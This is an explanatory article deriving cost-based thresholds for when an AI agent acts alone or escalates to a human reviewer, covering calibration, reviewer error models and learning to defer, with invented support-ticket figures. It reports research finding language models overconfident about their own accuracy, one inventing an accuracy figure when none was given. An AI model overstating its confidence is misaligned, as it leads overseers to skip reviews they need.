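# Human reviewer error and the threshold at which an AI agent should act alone

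## When should an agent act alone if the reviewer is always right?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. It might issue refunds, approve loans or remove abusive comments. Organisations usually let their agents escalate a case, which means passing it to a human reviewer instead of acting. If an agent escalates too rarely, its mistakes get through, but escalating every case saves nobody any work. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, the probability of being right above which the agent acts alone.

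*The Threshold Is a Price, Not a Percentage* (Rezvanjoo, 2026), an article in Towards Data Science, describes the usual practice as one line in a configuration file that sets the threshold at 0.90 for every decision. A single number is easy to understand and adjust, but it is wrong for most decisions. A short calculation shows why, and it is simplest if we first assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake, although no such reviewer exists.

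### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the agent has chosen an action and must either carry it out or escalate. Let p be the probability that the action is right, so 1 − p is the probability that it is wrong. Let L be the cost of a wrong action, including the money lost and the work of correcting it. Let c be the cost of one review, mostly the reviewer's time and the delay. The organisation pays c on every escalated case, even when the agent would have been right.

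If the agent acts, then with probability p nothing goes wrong and the cost is zero, and with probability 1 − p the cost is L. The expected cost (the average over many cases like this one) is therefore

p × 0 + (1 − p) × L = (1 − p)L.

If the agent escalates, the reviewer reaches the right decision, because this reviewer always does. The cost is c, with no uncertainty about it. Acting alone is cheaper when

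(1 − p)L < c.

Dividing both sides by L gives 1 − p < c/L, and rearranging gives the rule:

act alone when p > 1 − c/L.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 0.5 when a mistake costs twice as much as a review, 0.75 at four times, 0.9 at ten times and 0.99 at a hundred times. A fixed cutoff of 90% is therefore correct only when a mistake costs ten times as much as a review. If a review costs as much as the mistake it would prevent, the threshold is zero and the agent should never escalate.

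*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost if the agent's probabilities are accurate. The proof considers cases near the threshold. Just below it, acting has an expected cost slightly above c, so lowering the threshold would make the agent act in cases where it should ask. Just above it, acting has an expected cost slightly below c, so raising the threshold would add reviews that cost more than they save.

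A team that slightly misjudges L or c loses very little. Suppose a mistake is as bad as four reviews and, purely for illustration, the agent's p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. At the correct threshold of 0.75, the average loss per case is 0.875 of a review. It rises to 0.88 at a threshold of 0.70, 0.92 at 0.9, and 1.0 at 0.5, which is the same as escalating every case. Serious problems start when one threshold covers decisions whose losses differ by a factor of a hundred.

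### Chow's reject option

The rule predates AI agents and comes from work on machines that read printed characters, where leaving a smudged letter unread might be better than misreading it. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best possible rejection rule and a general relation between how often a system rejects and how often it errs.

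A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several categories. Chow's reject option lets it decline to answer, for a fixed penalty. In the modern notation, the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, so c is a fraction of the penalty for an error. The classifier calculates the probability of each category and rejects the input if the highest probability is no greater than 1 − c. If the penalty for an error is L instead of 1, the threshold is again 1 − c/L.

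*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two categories and a penalty of 0.2 for declining to answer. The classifier should answer whenever the probability of its preferred category exceeds 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. An agent's p therefore only needs to fall reliably on the correct side of the threshold, even if it is imprecise.

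Later work moved the rule closer to the agent's problem. *Learning with Rejection* gives, as one example of declining to answer, an automated telephone system that routes a caller to a customer representative, which is effectively escalation. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection penalty that can differ from one input to the next. When the penalty varies by case, so does the threshold, and there is no longer any reason to expect one threshold to suit a whole system.

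### Two support tickets

Rezvanjoo illustrates the point with invented figures for an agent that handles customer-support tickets, resolving some and routing others to a specialist. A review takes about three minutes of the specialist's time and costs £4. One ticket is a routine refund request, and mishandling it would cost £15 for a follow-up ticket and a goodwill credit. In the other, a customer reports a password change that they did not make. If the agent treats that ticket as routine and someone has taken over the account, the fraud losses and regulatory exposure come to £2,000, which Rezvanjoo calls a conservative estimate. The agent's p is 0.9 on both tickets.

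| | Routine refund | Possible account takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong action (L) | £15 | £2,000 |
| Cost of one review (c) | £4 | £4 |
| Threshold (1 − c/L) | 0.73 | 0.998 |
| Expected cost of acting at p = 0.9 | £1.50 | £200 |
| Cheaper choice | Act alone | Escalate |

Escalating either ticket costs £4, while acting alone carries an expected loss of £1.50 on the refund and £200 on the takeover. The agent should therefore act alone on the refund and escalate the takeover, even though it is equally confident about both. A fixed 90% cutoff that lets it act on both tickets adds £196 to the expected cost of the takeover.

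The example assumes that the agent can tell which kind of ticket it has, which is often uncertain in real support work. Rezvanjoo's answer is to average the cost of error over everything the ticket might be, weighted by probability. Suppose a ticket looks like a refund and the agent's p is 0.9. If the remaining 10% is all botched refunds, acting costs £1.50 on average, as before. If two percentage points of that 10% are disguised takeovers, acting costs 0.08 × £15 + 0.02 × £2,000, or £41.20, and the agent should escalate. It should escalate once the chance of a disguised takeover reaches about 1 in 800. Rezvanjoo also advises pricing a doubtful ticket as the worst thing it could plausibly be. This is simpler but much stricter, because nearly any refund ticket could conceivably hide a takeover, and an agent that priced them all at £2,000 would escalate nearly all of them.

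A single task can also need two thresholds, because one kind of error may do far more harm than the other. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough on a given day to harm migrating salmon. Its main scenario, also illustrative, sets the harm of a missed warm day at 100 times the burden of one review, and the harm of a false alarm at three times. With a perfect reviewer, the system should escalate a prediction of "safe" once its chance of being wrong passes 1% (p below 0.99), and a prediction of "warm" once that chance passes 33% (p below 0.67).

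### Calibration

This arithmetic assumes that the agent's reported probability, p, is calibrated, but nothing guarantees that it is. An agent is calibrated if, for example, it is right in about 90% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 90%.

Rezvanjoo considers an agent that states 0.95 confidence when its true chance of being right is 0.70. Its true chance of error is 30%, six times the 5% it uses in its calculation. On the refund ticket, the agent acts because 0.95 is well above the threshold of 0.73, and it calculates an expected cost of 75p. The true expected cost is £4.50, more than the £4 cost of a review, so the agent should have sent the ticket to the reviewer.

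DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's general result is that overstating an agent's probabilities by a constant amount has the same effect as lowering its threshold by that amount, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. Bias matters most when the threshold is high. An agent that overstates p by one percentage point on takeover tickets is in effect using a threshold of 0.988 instead of 0.998. At that threshold, its expected loss from acting is £24, six times the price of asking.

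An agent needs accurate estimates of its risk of error, not just a good ranking of cases by risk, because the rule for acting alone compares each estimate with a threshold. Yu and colleagues built an estimator of the river classifier's errors from six kinds of signal and compared it with Chow's rule applied to the classifier's own confidence. The new estimator ranked cases slightly better, scoring 0.889 against 0.869 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it led to worse decisions, with an average loss equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day against 0.416. The threshold was a 1% chance of error, so the estimator had to be accurate about very small risks, and it had only 1,195 past days to learn from, roughly a hundred of which contained errors.

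Older research and current software documentation both make cost-based thresholds depend on accurate probability estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for each category as a partial remedy. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, gives a credit-scoring example in which one kind of error costs five times as much as the other. It allows the user to set the threshold directly from the cost ratio, provided the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful.

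Language models often fail the condition. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight of them on yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve an application. They inferred the models' confidence from their behavior rather than asking them. They first supplied a hint with a stated accuracy and recorded how often each model escalated at each accuracy level. Then they removed the hint and used the new escalation rate to estimate the accuracy the model seemed to assume. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and experimental condition. The exact proportion deserves little weight because the method is indirect, the escalation curves were noisy, and the models are smaller or older than today's leading systems.

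GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was 80% on average, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But the gap between the two ranged from 38 points too low on some loan decisions to 27 points too high on some judgements of toxic comments. Anyone who checked only the average would have considered the model calibrated, and its thresholds would have been wrong in both directions.

In the same study, the researchers trained one small model to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the chance of error by how many times worse a mistake was than a review, and decide accordingly. With the hint, it almost always decided correctly. Without the hint, it still calculated correctly, but from an accuracy figure that it made up, typically between 75% and 85%. When a mistake was four times as bad as a review, which puts the threshold at 75%, only about half to two-thirds of its decisions were right.

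Rezvanjoo recommends that the team log each decision with its stated confidence, group the log by type of decision and confidence band, and check how often the agent was right in each group. If cases marked 90% come out right 78% of the time, the rule should use 0.78. Standard methods can fit a correction for all confidence levels. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from stated to actual probability, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never slopes downwards. The team has to repeat the exercise as the mix of cases changes, and check rare and expensive cases separately, though these are the hardest to check. With a threshold of 0.998, the team needs to distinguish an error rate of 2 in 1,000 from one of 10 in 1,000, and a desk that sees few takeovers will wait a long time before it has logged enough cases to do so.

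### The reviewer who never errs

Calibration concerns the agent's side of the comparison. The other side has so far consisted only of c. This was natural in Chow's version, because a rejected character left the system at a fixed loss and the calculation ignored what happened to it afterwards. An escalated support ticket stays in the system until a person decides it, so c is the full loss from escalating only if that person decides correctly.

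Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, examined the same structure with a second classifier, which takes more computation to run, in place of the reviewer. They showed that the best rule compares the two classifiers' chances of being right on the case at hand, and passes the case on when the improvement justifies the extra computation. The first classifier's confidence is enough on its own when the second is equally reliable on every case, and the simplest example is a second classifier that is always right. Rezvanjoo states the assumption that the reviewer is always right in one sentence before the formula, and drops it towards the end of the article by adding a term for the reviewer's mistakes. If the specialist sometimes approves a real takeover, asking costs more than £4.

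## How does the rule change when the reviewer can be wrong?

The extra cost depends on how the specialist works. A specialist might receive only the customer's message and decide the case from scratch, or might see the agent's proposed action and either approve or block it. Organisations call both human review, but the two setups need different formulas, which can give opposite answers on the takeover ticket. The reviewer error rates in the ticket examples are invented, like the prices.

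### A reviewer who decides afresh

Suppose the specialist never sees what the agent proposed. Let h, the reviewer error rate, be the probability that the specialist's decision is wrong. The organisation pays c for the review and then, with probability h, suffers the loss L anyway. Escalating therefore has an expected cost of

c + hL.

Acting alone still costs (1 − p)L, so it is cheaper when (1 − p)L < c + hL. Dividing by L and rearranging gives

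act alone when p > 1 − h − c/L.

The rule compares the agent's chance of being right with the reviewer's, which is 1 − h. Because asking costs money, the agent can act alone even if its chance is lower than the reviewer's by up to c/L. If h is zero, the threshold is the same as for a perfect reviewer.

On the takeover ticket, where L is £2,000 and c is £4, a reviewer error rate of 5% lowers the threshold from 0.998 to 0.948. If an agent's p is 0.97, acting alone has an expected cost of 0.03 × £2,000, or £60. Asking has an expected cost of £4 for the review plus 0.05 × £2,000 for the specialist's mistakes, or £104. A team that assumed a perfect reviewer would escalate this ticket and lose £44 on average.

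Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same threshold for a small language model that can hand a problem to a larger one. The larger model's chance of being right replaces 1 − h. Because the small model can hand over partway through an answer, Shaikh also counts the cost of finishing that answer. This cost raises the threshold early in the answer but no longer affects it by the last step. The basic derivation assumes that the larger model is equally likely to succeed on every problem, however doubtful the small model is. That assumption is strong for a human reviewer too, since a case that confuses the agent may well confuse a person.

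### Can a team ignore h?

Rezvanjoo gives the same formula and says h is "usually" small enough to ignore, except on ambiguous tickets. That depends on how h compares with c/L, which shrinks as mistakes get more serious. Each percentage point of h lowers the threshold by one point, whatever the stakes.

| | Routine refund | Possible account takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Review cost as a share of the loss (c/L) | 0.267 | 0.002 |
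| Threshold with a perfect reviewer | 0.733 | 0.998 |
| Threshold at h = 0.01 | 0.723 | 0.988 |
| Threshold at h = 0.05 | 0.683 | 0.948 |
| Expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes at h = 0.05 | £0.75 | £100 |

The reviewer's mistakes add 75p to a £4 review on the refund, so Rezvanjoo's remark is reasonable there. On the takeover they add £100, 25 times the price of the review. Even a specialist who gets one decision in 500 wrong would double the cost of a review there. In this model, then, the remark doesn't hold for the tickets that a cost-based threshold is meant to protect.

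However, the shift in the threshold changes the decision only when p lies between the old value and the new one. If the agent's p on the takeover ticket is 0.9, acting alone costs £200 and asking costs £104, so the agent should escalate whether or not the rule accounts for the specialist's errors. The specialist's error rate would have to exceed 9.8% to reverse that. In general, a team can ignore h on a case when h is well below (1 − p) − c/L, which is the agent's chance of error minus the highest chance of error at which it should act alone if the reviewer were perfect. This gap narrows as agents improve, so h changes the decision in more of their cases.

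The formula also caps the threshold at 1 − h. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold approaches 1 as the stakes rise, so decisions with high enough stakes always go to a person. But if h is 5%, an agent with a p of 0.96 should act alone even when a mistake would cost £10 million, because escalating would replace a 4% chance of that mistake with a 5% chance. This conclusion deserves some suspicion, because it assumes that the reviewer ignores everything the agent worked out and that every mistake by the reviewer costs as much as the agent's own.

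### A reviewer who approves or blocks

Now suppose the specialist sees the proposed action and decides whether it should go ahead, much as a factory inspector checks parts. Quality-control engineers have long used two error rates for inspectors. *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans* (Khan and Duffuaa, 2002) separates the probability of rejecting a good item from the probability of accepting a defective one. It also lists three costs that an economic inspection plan has to weigh: inspecting items, rejecting items (including good ones), and letting defective items reach customers.

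The same scheme works for an agent's proposals. Let the miss rate, m, be the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer approves. Let the false-alarm rate, f, be the share of right proposals that the reviewer blocks, and let F be the cost of one such block. The expected cost of asking is then

c + (1 − p)mL + pfF.

The middle term is the loss from the agent's mistakes that the reviewer misses. The last term is the loss from stopping the agent when it was right. A wrong proposal that the reviewer blocks adds only c. This assumes that someone can then handle the case properly with little further loss.

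Return to the takeover ticket with p at 0.97. The agent proposes to treat the ticket as routine, and a false alarm means freezing an honest customer's account. Say that costs £40 in apologies and a second call. If the specialist misses 30% of wrong proposals and blocks 5% of right ones, the cost of asking is

£4 + (0.03 × 0.3 × £2,000) + (0.97 × 0.05 × £40) = £4 + £18 + £1.94,

or about £24. Acting alone costs £60, so the agent should escalate. A specialist who misses nearly a third of the agent's mistakes sounds much worse than one who is wrong 5% of the time, yet asking this specialist costs less than a quarter as much. An expensive mistake now requires two failures on the same ticket, and at these rates both happen on only 0.9% of tickets.

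To find the threshold, set the cost of acting below the cost of asking and collect the terms in p:

act alone when p > [(1 − m)L − c] / [(1 − m)L + fF].

This comes to 0.996 on the takeover ticket, against 0.998 with a perfect reviewer. The formula is easier to read if the reviewer never raises a false alarm. With f at zero it becomes

act alone when p > 1 − [c / (1 − m)] / L,

which is the perfect-reviewer rule with the review cost multiplied by 1/(1 − m). A reviewer who catches 70% of mistakes gives 70% of the protection for the full price, so the £4 review is worth having only where a perfect review at £5.71 would be. The multiplier is 2 for a reviewer who misses half the mistakes and 10 for one who misses 90%. Even a tenfold increase only lowers the takeover threshold to 0.98. To bring it down to 0.948, the value that a 5% reviewer error rate produced in the fresh-decision model, the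 specialist would have to miss 96% of the agent's mistakes.

Misses also affect the threshold most at low stakes, which reverses the earlier pattern. This is because the multiplier acts on c/L, which is large when mistakes cost little. A 30% miss rate lowers the refund threshold by 11 percentage points, from 0.73 to 0.62, and the takeover threshold by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Misses still lose far more money on takeovers, but that loss doesn't favour letting the agent act alone, because the mistakes a reviewer misses would also have gone through without review.

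False alarms are different because the reviewer creates the loss. They also become more common relative to useful blocks as the agent improves. At a p of 0.97, the specialist rightly blocks 2.1% of all proposals and wrongly blocks 4.85%, so about seven in ten blocks are mistakes. At £40 each, these mistakes hardly matter. Acting alone would become cheaper on this ticket only if a false alarm cost more than roughly £780, though a needless freeze could cost that much if it stopped a customer from completing a house purchase.

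### Buying a lower miss rate

So far m has been a fixed property of the specialist, but specialists usually find more errors when they take longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, study reviewers who check drafts written by an AI system. In their model of selective checking, each further minute of review removes the same proportion of the draft's remaining risk of error. This is the approve-or-block model with a miss rate that the organisation can reduce by allowing more time for review.

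Suppose a three-minute review costs £4 and misses 30% of mistakes. On this curve, a six-minute review costs £8 and misses 9%. If p is 0.97 and there are no false alarms, the total expected cost is £22 with the three-minute review and £13.40 with the six-minute one. The total is lowest, at just under £13, when the review takes about seven minutes. A brief review saves more than it costs unless the agent's chance of error is below about 1 in 600.

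A high miss rate on an expensive ticket can therefore be a reason to review for longer rather than to let the agent act alone. How far this holds depends on the curve, which Bartolucci and Vivo assumed but did not measure. A more general version of their formula includes a floor for errors that no amount of checking reveals, such as those a specialist misses because they lack some fact about the customer.

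### Why the two models give different answers

The fresh-decision model is a special case of the approve-or-block model. Suppose the only possible decisions are to treat the ticket as routine or to freeze the account, and a specialist who ignores the agent's proposal is wrong 5% of the time, whichever decision is correct. The specialist will agree with 5% of the agent's wrong proposals and contradict 5% of its right ones, so m and f are both 0.05 in the approve-or-block model.

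If F equals L, wrongly overruling the agent costs £2,000. At a p of 0.97, the cost of asking is then £4 for the review, £3 for misses and £97 for false alarms. The total is £104, as the fresh-decision formula gave, and almost all of it comes from cases where the specialist overruled the agent when it was right.

That price is not realistic for this ticket, because a needless freeze annoys a customer, while a missed takeover hands the account to a thief. If a needless freeze costs £40 and the specialist's error rate stays at 5%, the cost of asking falls to about £9, and the agent should escalate. The earlier result favoured the agent because it priced a needless freeze as if it were fraud.

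Some decisions do have equally bad errors in both directions. Suppose an agent is choosing which of two suppliers should receive a large payment that nobody can recover. The money is lost if the agent picks the wrong supplier, or if it picks the right one and the reviewer overrules it. Here F is about as large as L, so the ceiling of 1 − h applies, along with its uncomfortable conclusion about very expensive decisions.

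The threshold therefore depends on what happens after the reviewer wrongly overrules the agent. When the case merely stops or waits, F is usually small and the threshold stays close to its perfect-reviewer value. When the reviewer's choice takes effect immediately and irreversibly, F can be close to L, and a small error rate can move the threshold a long way towards letting the agent act alone. These consequences matter more than how the buttons are labelled, since a reviewer who can edit an action before approving it may turn a right action into a harmful one.

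The two models also differ when the agent is worse than it reports. In the fresh-decision model, the agent's quality has no effect on the cost of asking, so escalation limits the damage from a bad agent. Yu and colleagues prove a version of this for their river classifier. If every unfamiliar case goes to a reviewer, the expected cost is at most the cost of the review plus the reviewer's error rate times the cost of the worst mistake. They moved the classifier to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days. Sending every day to a reviewer had the lowest cost at eight of the ten, but only with a perfect reviewer and no limit on the number of reviews. With a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, their upper bound rises from the cost of one review per day to the cost of six.

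An approve-or-block reviewer offers less protection when the agent is wrong more often, because there are more wrong proposals for the reviewer to miss. If the agent reports a p of 0.97 on takeover tickets but is right only 70% of the time, asking costs £185 instead of £24. That is still much less than the £600 cost of acting alone, but the team would have badly underestimated the losses remaining after review.

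### Why a miss rate must never be entered as h

The reviewer error rate, h, and the miss rate, m, are both percentages that describe a reviewer's mistakes, so someone filling in a configuration file could easily confuse them. The reviewer error rate is a share of all the cases the reviewer decides, whereas the miss rate is a share of only the cases in which the agent's proposal was wrong.

Suppose a test finds that the specialist misses 30% of the agent's mistakes, and the team enters 0.3 as h. The takeover threshold falls to 0.698. An agent with a p of 0.7 then acts alone at an expected cost of £600, when asking would have cost about £185. The confusion costs the organisation about £415 on each such ticket, and these are the cases where the agent is least reliable.

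The share of cases that end in a missed error is the agent's error rate multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) uses the same product to calculate how many items contain an error missed by a screening model, which checks other models' work and sends doubtful items to a language model for a fuller review. The arithmetic is the same for a human reviewer. If the agent is wrong on 3% of tickets and the specialist misses 30% of those errors, 0.9% of tickets end in a missed error. If the agent is wrong on 30% of tickets, the figure is 9% at the same miss rate.

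One could convert m and f into an equivalent h by dividing the expected loss from the reviewer's mistakes by L. On the takeover ticket, this equivalent is about 1% when p is 0.97 and about 9% when p is 0.7. But this h changes with p, so a single number in the configuration file cannot represent it.

The opposite mistake is also expensive. In the supplier payment example, a wrong decision loses £2,000 in either direction, a review costs £4, and the reviewer decides afresh and errs 5% of the time. If the team enters that 5% as a miss rate and leaves out false alarms, asking appears to cost £7 when p is 0.97. It actually costs £104, so the agent will escalate payments it should have made itself.

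In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) considers software that reads figures from invoices and bank statements and can send a doubtful figure to a person. Lonkar gives each reviewed figure a residual error probability, the chance that it is still wrong after review, and shows that review is worthwhile only when the software's chance of being right is below 1 minus the residual error probability minus c/L. If that expression is zero or negative, review is never worthwhile. The expression is the fresh-decision threshold with the residual error probability in place of h.

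The algebra is correct if the residual error is constant. But Lonkar's reviewer sees the software's reading along with an image of the relevant part of the document, and confirms or corrects that reading. The residual error must therefore depend on how often the reading was wrong before review.

Suppose the reviewer misses 30% of wrong readings and wrongly alters 1% of right ones. After review, 15.5% of figures are wrong if the software was right half the time, but only 1.3% if it was right 99% of the time. A team that reviewed a batch on which the software was 90% accurate would measure a residual error of 3.9% and might use that rate for every figure. At the takeover ticket's prices, this would give a threshold of 0.959, whereas using the two separate error rates gives 0.983. The team would therefore accept a figure with a p of 0.97 without review, at an expected cost of £60, when review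 would have reduced the cost to about £41.

The constant makes review look worse than it is on the software's better readings, because it includes mistakes from the harder ones. Lonkar notes that a practical model may need to allow for correlated errors, differences in skill between reviewers and errors introduced during review. Lonkar also recommends reporting the reviewer's false-accept and false-correction rates separately, and a better formula needs both. The work is theoretical and contains no measurements of reviewers, so it does not show how much the residual error varies in practice.

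### Pricing the reviewer's two kinds of mistake

Yu and colleagues give the reviewer a single accuracy but apply the unequal prices of the salmon example to the reviewer's mistakes as well, at 100 reviews for a missed warm day and three for a false alarm. Write w for the probability that the day is warm. A reviewer who errs at rate h, equally often on warm and cool days, makes the expected cost of escalation

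1 + h × [100w + 3(1 − w)].

The classifier should escalate when the expected cost of its own error is greater than the expected cost of escalating. Suppose it calls a day safe, but the day has a 3% chance of being warm. Letting the prediction stand has an expected cost of 3, and escalating to a reviewer who is right 95% of the time has an expected cost of about 1.3, so the system should escalate. If we had assigned a cost of 100 to every reviewer mistake, escalating would have appeared to cost 6 and the system would have acted alone.

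A fallible reviewer affects the two predictions very differently. For a "safe" prediction, the chance of error at which the system should escalate rises from 1% with a perfect reviewer to 1.2% with one who is right 95% of the time and 2.7% with one who is right 70% of the time, so the decision stays largely with the human. For a "warm" prediction, a perfect reviewer was worth asking when the chance of error was above 33%, but a 95% reviewer is never worth asking. Leaving the prediction alone risks at most the small loss from a false alarm, while the reviewer might cancel a correct warning, for a loss of 100. Warm predictions are not worth reviewing if the reviewer is wrong more than about 1% of the time.

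Yu and colleagues prove that if reviewers can take only a fixed number of cases, the system should send those with the largest expected saving, which is the cost of acting alone minus the cost of asking. It should stop before reaching that number if the saving falls to zero.

### How accurate must the reviewer be?

Yu and colleagues show that the relevant comparison between the reviewer's accuracy and the model's covers only the escalated cases. Review changes nothing on the cases that the model keeps, so it raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the escalated ones.

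Suppose an agent is right on 95% of all cases but on only 70% of the tenth that it escalates. A reviewer who gets 85% of the escalated cases right raises the accuracy of the whole system from 95% to 96.5%, even though 85% is lower than the agent's overall accuracy.

In the river test, the classifier was right on 93.05% of the days that the policy escalated, so the predicted break-even accuracy for a reviewer is also 93.05%. Overall accuracy was 92.7% without review. It fell to 91.3% with a reviewer who was 90% accurate and rose to 93.6% with one who was 95% accurate, which fits the prediction.

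The test is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, a program simulated the reviewers by taking the true answer for each escalated day and flipping it with a fixed probability, with results averaged over 200 runs. This checks the algebra but provides no evidence about people. Second, the classifier's accuracy on escalated days was almost the same as its overall accuracy of 92.7%, so the test could hardly distinguish which of the two figures the reviewer has to beat. They are close because the policy escalates by cost. It sends many "safe" predictions that are probably right, because a rare miss has such a high cost, and keeps many "warm" predictions that are more doubtful.

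For the same reason, the break-even point for accuracy is a poor guide to whether review is worthwhile. With a perfect reviewer, the policy had an expected cost equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day, 78.4% less than the cost of letting all the classifier's predictions stand, which was about 2.6. With a reviewer who was right 70% of the time, and no allowance for the reviewer's errors, the policy's cost was 1.994. The policy escalated the same days in both cases, so the expected cost at other accuracy levels lies on a straight line through these two points. That line can be used to calculate how accurate the reviewer must be for the policy to beat each alternative.

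| What review has to beat | Break-even reviewer accuracy |
|---|---|
| The classifier's accuracy on escalated days | 93% |
| The cost of letting the classifier's predictions stand (about 2.6 a day) | 57% |
| The cost of an automatic rule that allows for unequal errors (0.596 a day) | 99.4% |

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time makes the system less accurate but cuts its cost by more than half, from about 2.6 to 1.04. Even a reviewer little better than a coin flip would save money compared with the classifier's ordinary predictions, because they would catch some of the misses, which cost 100 each, while adding many false alarms that cost only 3 each.

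The classifier normally calls a day warm when it estimates the probability of warmth at above 50%. Because a miss is weighted 33 times as heavily as a false alarm, a threshold of about 3% would work better. The last row of the table shows an automatic policy from Yu and colleagues with a cost-sensitive threshold of this kind. Its cost was 0.596 with no reviewer, so adjusting the classifier alone could provide nearly all of the apparent benefit of review.

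They also tested a policy that allows for the reviewer's errors. With a reviewer who was right 70% of the time, this change cut escalation from 44.0% of days to 36.8% and reduced the daily cost from 1.994 to 1.563. Accuracy was still only 0.842. The corrected policy cost more than two and a half times as much as the adjusted automatic rule, because it could only ask a poor reviewer or accept the classifier's original prediction.

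The support agent may have a similar option, which is to freeze the account itself. If p is the probability that the takeover ticket is routine, freezing costs p × £40. When p is 0.97, freezing costs £38.80, which is less than treating the ticket as routine (£60) but more than asking the approve-or-block specialist (£24). When p is 0.9, freezing costs £36, while asking costs about £66 because more takeovers get past the specialist. The agent should then act alone and freeze the account, even though it thinks the ticket is probably routine.

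## Why is the effect largest on ambiguous cases?

Every calculation so far has given the reviewer the same error rate on all cases of a given kind, but reviewers find some cases harder than others. Let h now be the chance that the reviewer gets this particular case wrong. The comparison for a reviewer who decides afresh still holds, and we can rearrange it as

escalate when (1 − p) − h > c/L.

The left side is the gap between the agent's chance of error and the reviewer's, so even a very unsure agent has no reason to ask a reviewer who would be just as unsure.

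Suppose a customer disputes a charge. Refunding a valid charge or refusing a fair claim costs about £400. A review takes nine minutes and costs £12, so c/L is 0.03. These costs and the error rates below are invented.

| Disputed charge | Agent's chance of error (1 − p) | Reviewer's chance of error (h) | Gap | Cost of acting alone | Cost of escalating | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
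| Nearly clear | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | £20 | £16 | Escalate |
| Doubtful | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | £80 | £44 | Escalate |
| Ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | £200 | £204 | Act alone |

The agent should act alone only on the third ticket, the one it is least sure about. With a perfect reviewer, escalating that ticket would have saved the most, £188. But the reviewer's mistakes raise the cost of asking by hL, which is £4 on the first ticket, £32 on the second and £192 on the third, more than the £188 saving. Reviewer error changes the comparison most on ambiguous cases because h is largest there.

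A team might try to allow for this by measuring the reviewer's average error rate. Over these three tickets the average is 0.19, which puts the threshold at 1 − 0.19 − 0.03, or 0.78. The agent then acts alone on the first two tickets and escalates the third. All three choices are wrong, and together they cost £44 more than the best allocation. If the team had assumed a perfect reviewer, the agent would have escalated all three tickets, at an extra cost of only £4. Using an average error rate can therefore be worse than ignoring reviewer error when most of the reviewer's mistakes fall on a few hard cases.

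### The learning-to-defer rule

Machine-learning researchers call this problem learning to defer. Madras and colleagues proposed the framework in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), and Mozannar and Sontag worked out the optimal rule and a way to learn it in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). In their system, a rejector decides whether a classifier or a human expert should answer each case. If all errors are equally bad and there is no penalty for asking the expert, the best rejector defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on that case. Jitkrittum and colleagues add a fixed penalty for asking, which turns this into the gap rule above.

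With several reviewers, the rule compares the classifier with whichever expert is most likely to be right on that case (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*). The ambiguous charge in the table is not worth sending to a general specialist, but it might be worth sending to a payments lawyer who costs £40 and is wrong 20% of the time, because the expected cost would then be £120 instead of £200.

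Mozannar and Sontag learn the rule from past cases, each recorded with the right answer and the expert's answer. They treat "defer" as one more category the program can choose. Training rewards that choice only on cases the expert got right, so the program learns which kinds of case the expert handles well.

A simpler method estimates the AI's and the human reviewer's chances of error separately and then compares them. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues made an early case for this method in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019). They argued that people had confused two questions: whether an algorithm outperforms experts on a task, and which instances of the task it should handle. They reported that even basic allocation heuristics improved results in heavily studied medical applications, and that the gains depended on estimating both chances of error for each case.

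Mozannar and Sontag object that a classifier trained without regard to the expert may waste its capacity on cases the expert will take anyway. They imagine two groups of cases, with an expert who is perfect on the larger one. A simple classifier trained on everything fits neither group well. If it concentrates on the smaller group and the rejector sends the larger one to the expert, the system does as well as possible. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022), Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss from training the classifier and rejector separately is small when the classifier is much more flexible. Separate training can also use past cases that no reviewer saw. An organisation that buys a large general model and can't retrain it probably gives up little by using separate training.

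Both p and the estimate of the reviewer's chance of being right have to be calibrated, because an error of five percentage points in either one shifts the gap between them by five points. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) points out that Mozannar and Sontag's training method can estimate the expert's "probability" of being right as above 1, and develops a version whose estimates always stay between 0 and 1.

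### The middle band

Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that a single threshold on the agent's confidence is enough if ranking the cases by the agent's doubt gives the same order as ranking them by the gap. The three disputed charges don't meet this condition, because the agent's chance of error rises from 0.05 to 0.20 to 0.50, while the gap rises from 0.04 to 0.12 and then falls to 0.02. With a single threshold, it is impossible to send the first two charges to the reviewer and leave the third to the agent.

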